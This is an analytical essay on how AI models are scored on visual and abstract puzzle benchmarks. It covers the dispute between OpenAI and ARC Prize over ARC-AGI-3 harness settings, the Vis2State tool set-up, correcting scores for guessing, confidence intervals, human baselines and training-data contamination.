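OpenAI started the argument in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored low. It found that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 past frames, and fewer if a move produced an animation of several frames.

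When OpenAI turned on preserved reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products, so a test without them measures performance no customer would get. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra on non-public games also support it.

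ARC Prize had already defended a minimal set-up in *ARC-AGI-3*, for three reasons. The first is that if every model gets the same interface, a difference in scores comes from the models. The second is that people at the testing centre solve the games without special preparation, and a generally intelligent system should too. The third is that testing with a set-up designed for the games partly measures the intelligence of its designers.

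ARC Prize had evidence for the third point. It hired researchers to build set-ups around three public games, then tried these on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one set-up, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize fairly concluded that such gains don't carry over to new games. It also concluded that the format of the interface wasn't holding models back, but this goes too far. Success in one game shows that winning is possible with that format, but the format could still lower scores. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled the score, even though they contain no knowledge of the games.

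In his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly distinguishes between set-ups made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, which he rules out, and general settings that any customer can use, which he accepts. He admits that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, but thinks that is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

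The adapter score seems the better guide to whether a model can learn a game. A person who forgot every thought after each move, and had only a few notes to go on, would also play badly, and nobody would blame their reasoning. But the standard score still measures something useful, namely whether a model knows what is worth writing down. (Tufa Labs' agent also throws away its oldest messages and keeps only its instructions and recent history, so losing old messages isn't always fatal.)

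Set-ups built around the games can raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% with Schema, against 13.3% in the official set-up and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The 95.4% is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

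In an earlier case, on version 2, the company Poetiq built a set-up that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. Chollet and colleagues report that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition openly scores the whole system. Teams enter open-source systems that must run offline within limits on computing power and time. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the version 2 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks, according to Faisal, and three other teams also passed the 85% target. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%, and that contest's 700,000-dollar grand prize is still unclaimed.

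Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes his entry, which used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs that turn the example inputs into their outputs, and another agent inspects and revises the results. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its ideas in short batches of moves, then records confirmed and rejected rules in files it can reread later. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware and trained some versions further on records of earlier runs. He credits the scores to many such choices together, so they are weak evidence of how well Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would do if it were simply given the tasks.

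### Writing down the puzzle before solving it

In ARC-AGI, the model receives an exact description of the grid. In most visual puzzles, it has to produce that description itself. Jin and colleagues built Vis2State, a set-up that helps the model do this without extra training.

The model first inspects the picture. It can enlarge a region, read the exact colour of a pixel, highlight edges, or have a tool find all the connected areas of one colour. It then writes down the puzzle's "state", a structured list of the objects, relations, constraints and goal, in whatever form suits the puzzle. Finally, it writes a program that computes a solution from the state alone, without access to the picture, much as CLEVR's functional programs run only on the scene graph. If the result looks wrong, the model can correct the state, the program or both.

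Take a puzzle from AlgoPuzzleVQA, where a player has to push a box to a flag in as few pushes as possible. Without tools, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash placed the flag two cells below the box and answered that two downward pushes would do. It had the position wrong, and it had also missed a wall directly above the box, which stops the player from standing there to push down. With Vis2State, the same model recorded these positions:

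| Item | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 | 3 |
| Flag | 3 | 4 |
| Wall above the box | 1 | 3 |
| Player | 4 | 4 |

Its program then searched the possible sequences of pushes, checking before each push that the player could reach the right spot, and found that the minimum was four.

Keeping the state separate from the program makes it easier to tell which one to fix than when both are mixed in one piece of code. If the model has misread a wall, the error is in the state, and if the player can walk through walls, the error is in the program.

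### Which parts of Vis2State help

Jin and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model with each part of the system added or left out. The scores are in percent:

| Set-up | AlgoPuzzleVQA | VisualPuzzles | VisuLogic | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 82.3 | 61.6 | 35.5 | 85.2 |
| Code only | 90.0 | 64.0 | 37.7 | 89.5 |
| Image tools only | 92.1 | 72.0 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
| Code and image tools | 96.9 | 73.5 | 43.1 | 91.7 |
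| Vis2State | 97.8 | 75.0 | 49.1 | 93.3 |

Image tools alone provide most of the gain on all four collections. This supports the view that perception limits this model, although looking at the image again also lets it reason for longer. Code helps most on AlgoPuzzleVQA, where many puzzles need a long search.

The explicit state, Vis2State's new idea, adds only one or two points on three of the collections and six on VisuLogic. Some of this gain may come from extra reasoning rather than the state, because Vis2State produces 1.7 to 2.8 times as much output as the set-up with code and image tools. The experiment doesn't include a version that produces as much output without the state.

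A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gained between 7 and 12 points from Vis2State, so the benefit isn't peculiar to DeepSeek.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the programs use the state by altering it in 400 correctly solved puzzles so that a different option became right. The unchanged programs gave the new answer in 98% of cases on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% on PuzzleVQA. In these puzzles at least, the model hadn't simply worked out the answer beforehand and written it into the code.

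### The errors that remain

Without tools, DeepSeek's model got 1,709 questions wrong across the four collections. Vis2State corrected 971 of them, or 57%. It fixed 76% of the errors in search and calculation, 55% of those in perception, and 51% of those in finding the rule or setting up the problem. A program can search a maze reliably, but the model still has to work out which rule the puzzle follows.

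It also changed 245 answers from right to wrong, compared with 978 from wrong to right, a few of which were lucky guesses. VisuLogic accounted for 102 of the 245, though some of those earlier right answers may also have been luck, since guessing gets a quarter of its questions right.

The gains are very uneven across types of puzzle:

| Type of puzzle | No tools (%) | Vis2State (%) |
|---|---|---|
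| Mazes (AlgoPuzzleVQA) | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Colour Hue (AlgoPuzzleVQA) | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| Map colouring (AlgoPuzzleVQA) | 66.0 | 81.0 |
| Shifts, rotations and reflections (VisuLogic) | 38.2 | 68.4 |
| Folding and rebuilding solids (VisuLogic) | 37.7 | 39.8 |
| Shapes (PuzzleVQA) | 70.5 | 72.0 |

Mazes and grids of tiles are easy to write down as lists of cells, and a standard algorithm can solve the puzzle once the list is correct. Map colouring is also easy for a program, so most of the remaining errors there probably come from misread borders. Folding puzzles hardly improved, perhaps because image tools can't show a solid from another side. o3 also did poorly on changes of viewpoint in *VRIQ*.

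### When to count the tools

Before Vis2State, the DeepSeek model solved 41% of mazes. With Vis2State, a program traces the paths, so it would be misleading to say that the model learned to trace them by eye. The model still had to read the walls correctly, recognize that the puzzle was a search problem, and write code that solved it. These are real abilities, which an engineer would also use to solve a large number of mazes.

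Whether a tool spoils a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. A rotation puzzle usually tests whether the solver can imagine the turned figure, so a tool that rotates the picture does the task being measured. In a box-pushing puzzle, a search program might be unsuitable for a test of planning but useful for a test of vision, because it removes planning errors and leaves mostly errors in reading the image.

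A developer checking whether a new visual encoder is better than the old one needs the score without tools, on puzzles given as images, because a tool that enlarges every detail could hide the encoder's weaknesses. A company that wants software to read floor plans should test the whole system with the tools it would use, and record the cost.

Comparisons with people need particular care when a model has tools. With Vis2State, the DeepSeek model scored 75.0% on VisualPuzzles, equal to the human median, but the system had code and pixel measurements, which the volunteers presumably did not. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG, a set-up in which GPT-6 Astra can write and run code, as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In a maze game with guards, for example, Astra wrote separate programs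 for finding paths, combat and predicting patrols.

It's hard to separate a model's own ability from the help it gets from tools. ARC Prize enables no extra tools by default, but *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model might use its own tools on the provider's computers, where testers can't see them. The paper also expects the best ideas from outside set-ups to be built into the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. If Vis2State's method is also built into models, a future "no tools" score may include its effect.

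## Chance, human baselines and contamination

VisuLogic consists of four-choice puzzles designed to be hard to put into words. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.8% on it, and people averaged 51.4%. Both scores overstate the share of puzzles the solver could do, because guessing every answer would score about 25%.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share k of the puzzles and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the probability of a lucky guess, the solver's accuracy will be k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

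k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Corrected for a 25% chance of guessing right, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score falls from 44.8% to (0.448 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 26%. Out of 1,000 puzzles, it would solve 264 and guess on the other 736, getting 184 of those right by luck, for a total of 448. The same correction lowers the human average to about 35%.

The correction comes from educational testing, and *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) applies a version of it to VLMs that read charts. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, expresses it as a penalty, giving one point for a right answer and subtracting 1/(K − 1) for a wrong one, where K is the number of choices. Under this rule, Gemini's total would be 448 − 552/3 = 264, the same as before. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on the audiovisual arts, applies the correction to each question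 separately because the number of choices varies. A raw score of 40% becomes 20% with four choices but 31% with eight.

The formula assumes that a solver either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who can always rule out two of the four choices, but no more, will score 50%, and the formula will give 33%, as if they knew a third of the answers. It can also give negative numbers. GLM 4.5V's 3.5% on the eight-choice string matrices, where it probably often gave no answer, becomes −10%. Testers also treat missing answers differently. Jin and colleagues, following VisualPuzzles, replace a missing answer with a random choice, which will be right a quarter of the time. If the answer can be worked out from the choices alone, as in the original RAVEN, a context-blind model's score is a better baseline than chance.

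Another option is to make guessing harder. For tests with five choices, *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) asks a yes-or-no question about each choice and gives credit only if all five replies are right. This cuts the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With similar changes to the other tests, the average score fell from 22.47% to 2.89%. But the new format is also harder for a solver who isn't guessing. A model that judges each choice correctly 90% of the time would get credit on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of items if its errors were independent. Its score would not be comparable with human scores from the original format.

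### Sampling error and rankings

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 113 of the 141 abstract matrices in *VRIQ*, or 80.1%. On another 141 puzzles of the same kind it would probably get a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much such scores would typically vary:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.80 × 0.20 / 141 ) ≈ 0.034.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the margin here is 6.6 points.

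Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals from this formula are too narrow for small tests. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when n is large. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets ten out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certainly 100%. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains all the true accuracies reasonably compatible with the observed score. For ten out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also finds that the Wilson interval is one of the two best for right-or-wrong questions.

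Bowyer and colleagues add that each part of a benchmark needs its own interval, and these can be wide. Here are VRIQ's scores in percent for two kinds of abstract puzzle, with Wilson intervals in brackets:

| Model | Matrices (141 puzzles) | Odd one out (106 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1 (72.8–85.9) | 65.1 (55.6–73.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 (52.0–68.0) | 30.2 (22.3–39.5) |
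| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1 (38.1–54.3) | 60.4 (50.9–69.2) |

GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly ahead on matrices. Its five-puzzle lead over Claude on odd-one-out puzzles could easily be luck, and so could its seven-puzzle drop on matrices between medium and high effort.

One model can still be better than another when their intervals overlap. Gemini's and Claude's intervals for matrices overlap slightly, but the gap between their scores is 14.2 points, with a margin of error of 11.5, so Gemini's lead is probably real. Since both models answered the same puzzles, comparing them puzzle by puzzle would usually be more precise.

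Ranking models in every category also increases the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. Three models and five categories allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If all three models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one comparison would look statistically significant at the 5% level. VRIQ's 21 models allow far more comparisons, so small differences in rank within a category mean very little.

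### How the human scores came about

Human averages have sampling error too, and they depend on who took the test and under what conditions:

| | VisuLogic | VisualPuzzles | VRIQ, abstract puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 graduate students in science and engineering | 70 college-level volunteers | 20 unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 55 |
| Puzzles per person | 10 | A random subset | 30, from the abstract and natural sets |
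| Time per puzzle | 2 to 5 minutes allowed | 78 seconds on average | No limit |
| Type of score | Average | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Average |
| Score (%) | 51.4 | 57.5, 75.0 and 89.3 | 90.3 |

VRIQ's human score on abstract matrices, 88.3%, comes from 60 answers to 30 of the puzzles. People scored eight points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the margin of error on that difference is more than ten points, so the data don't show that people are better at these matrices.

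People score 51% on VisuLogic and 90% on VRIQ. Puzzle selection is a more likely cause of this gap than the participants' ability, since the lower score belongs to graduate students in technical subjects. The VRIQ team kept a puzzle only if two people solved it independently and agreed on the answer, which would remove many of the puzzles that people get wrong. Xu and colleagues reviewed VisuLogic's puzzles by hand to confirm that they were valid, but don't mention such a test. The time limit may also have lowered the students' scores.

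Xu and colleagues also tested people with hints that pointed towards the solution without giving the answer. The human average rose from 51.4% to 83.6%, so the students' main difficulty had been finding the rule. With hints, they solved every puzzle about shifts, rotations and reflections, but only 68.5% of spatial puzzles, such as folding, perhaps because they still had to imagine the result even when they knew what to do. The same kind of hint helped models much less. GPT-4o rose from 26.3% to 30.0%, and the best of the four models tested reached 37.0%. Those models, from 2024 and early 2025, evidently had problems besides finding the rule.

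"Above human" therefore means something different on each collection. A model could beat the human average on VisuLogic even if it couldn't solve almost two-thirds of the puzzles and had to guess on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the Vis2State tools, at 49.1%, is already within the margin of error of that average. To beat the human average on VRIQ's abstract puzzles, a model would have to solve about 87% of them, after correcting for guessing. On VisualPuzzles, a model needs 75.0% to match the median volunteer and 89.3% to reach the 95th percentile.

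Percentiles show how much people differ, which an average does not, but luck exaggerates the differences when each person sees only a few puzzles. On VisualPuzzles' inductive puzzles, the 5th percentile is 0%, far below what guessing would give, presumably because some volunteers saw only a handful of them. Luck also raises the 95th percentile score. A model that answers all 1,168 puzzles gets much less help from luck, so it would have to be better than the 95th percentile of human ability to reach that score.

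Such problems are common in human baselines. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI research and concluded that the methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They offer a checklist for reporting who took part and how. VRIQ does fairly well by this standard because it publishes its participants' instructions and recruitment method, but its group of 20 volunteers is small.

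### Puzzles from public examinations

Many visual puzzles come from public examinations, so they may be in models' training data. Song and colleagues drew on China's civil service examination, as did MM-IQ. The web pages used for VisuLogic included the answers with the questions, and a company gathering training data could have collected the same pages.

A model trained on a puzzle may have memorized the answer, which makes its score meaningless. It may instead have learned the kind of rule that test designers often use. That is closer to what a well-prepared human candidate does, but the puzzle is still a poor test of how the model handles something new.

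VRIQ altered the examination puzzles it used, changing the shapes, numbers, orientation or style but keeping the rule. This should stop a model from matching the picture to a remembered answer, but a model could still apply a remembered rule. VRIQ acknowledges that it can't rule out contamination. It doesn't report scores on the original puzzles, which would help to show how much the changes matter.

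The scores it does report give some indirect evidence about contamination. The 17 older models averaged 26.8% on the abstract puzzles, close to chance, so any exposure to the originals had helped them little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8% on the abstract rotation puzzles, which the team generated with their own program, so memory of old examinations can't explain that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on the newly written natural matrices (89.7%) than on the abstract ones (60.3%), whereas contamination would produce the opposite pattern. None of this is conclusive, because the sets also differ in difficulty. The team also made some of the natural images with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may favour models from the same families.

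Generating fresh puzzles keeps a model from memorizing the exact items, but it can still learn the templates. Sule and colleagues trained a small model partly on PuzzleVQA's 20 templates, and it improved greatly on those templates but hardly at all on the Turkish examination puzzles. Training seems to help less when the puzzles are more varied. Xu and colleagues trained two models on puzzles like VisuLogic's, after checking that none overlapped with the test. Reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers raised the models' scores by at most 5.6 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised one score by 2.4 points and lowered the other by half a point.

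New puzzles can also end up in training data once they are public. VRIQ's puzzles are already online, and its team can only discourage people from training on them.

Private test sets, such as the tasks ARC Prize holds back, protect best against memorised answers because the answers never appear online. The company that runs a model may still see the puzzles when testers submit them. Outside researchers also can't check a private test for flaws. Two teams found the fault in RAVEN's answer choices because they could examine the data.

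### Does a matrix score predict other abilities?

Raven's test is useful for people largely because their scores on it correlate with their scores on very different tests. Haznitrama and colleagues looked for a similar general factor in language models. They found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in the results of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, coding and tool use. Its correlation with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

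Matrices were not among the ten benchmarks, so this analysis can't show whether they measure the same factor. For that, Haznitrama and colleagues had only the models they tested themselves:

| Score | Compared with | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices as pictures | Average of 11 benchmarks | 10 | 0.09 | −0.57 to 0.68 |
| Matrices as pictures | ARC-AGI-2 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
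| All three psychological tests | Average of 11 benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |

(The intervals are calculated here with the standard formula for correlations.)

The first interval is so wide that the true correlation could be strong, absent or negative. The second result suggests that matrices and ARC-AGI-2 have something in common. Models usually receive ARC-AGI-2 as numbers, so what they share probably isn't visual perception. But the result comes from only six models, and the researchers calculated many correlations, some of which would look strong by chance. The last result is the most solid, but it combines matrices with tests of working memory and mental flexibility, and includes text versions of all three. It therefore doesn't show that picture matrices predict anything on their own.

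There is better evidence that scores on one set of visual puzzles predict scores on another. Jin and colleagues list VisualPuzzles and VisuLogic scores for nine models without the Vis2State tools, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.90. It drops to about 0.75 if we leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is far ahead on both. The two benchmarks contain similar kinds of puzzle, so saying that one predicts the other is a much weaker claim than the one psychologists make for Raven's test.

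Song and colleagues found that models' scores in different VisualPuzzles categories had correlations between 0.11 and 0.94, with the highest between algorithmic and deductive puzzles. They suggest that the high correlations could mean models use the same shortcuts in several categories, whereas people may rely on separate mental processes. But a high correlation is not by itself a sign of shortcuts, because people's scores on different mental tests also correlate, as Spearman noticed.

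A general factor among models may also have a different cause from the one among people. The 156 models differ greatly in size, age and training compute, and many are versions of one another. A newer, larger model tends to be better at coding, science and mathematics together, even if those skills have little to do with each other inside the model. To find out whether matrix scores predict other abilities, researchers would need scores for many more models and would have to compare models of similar size and age.
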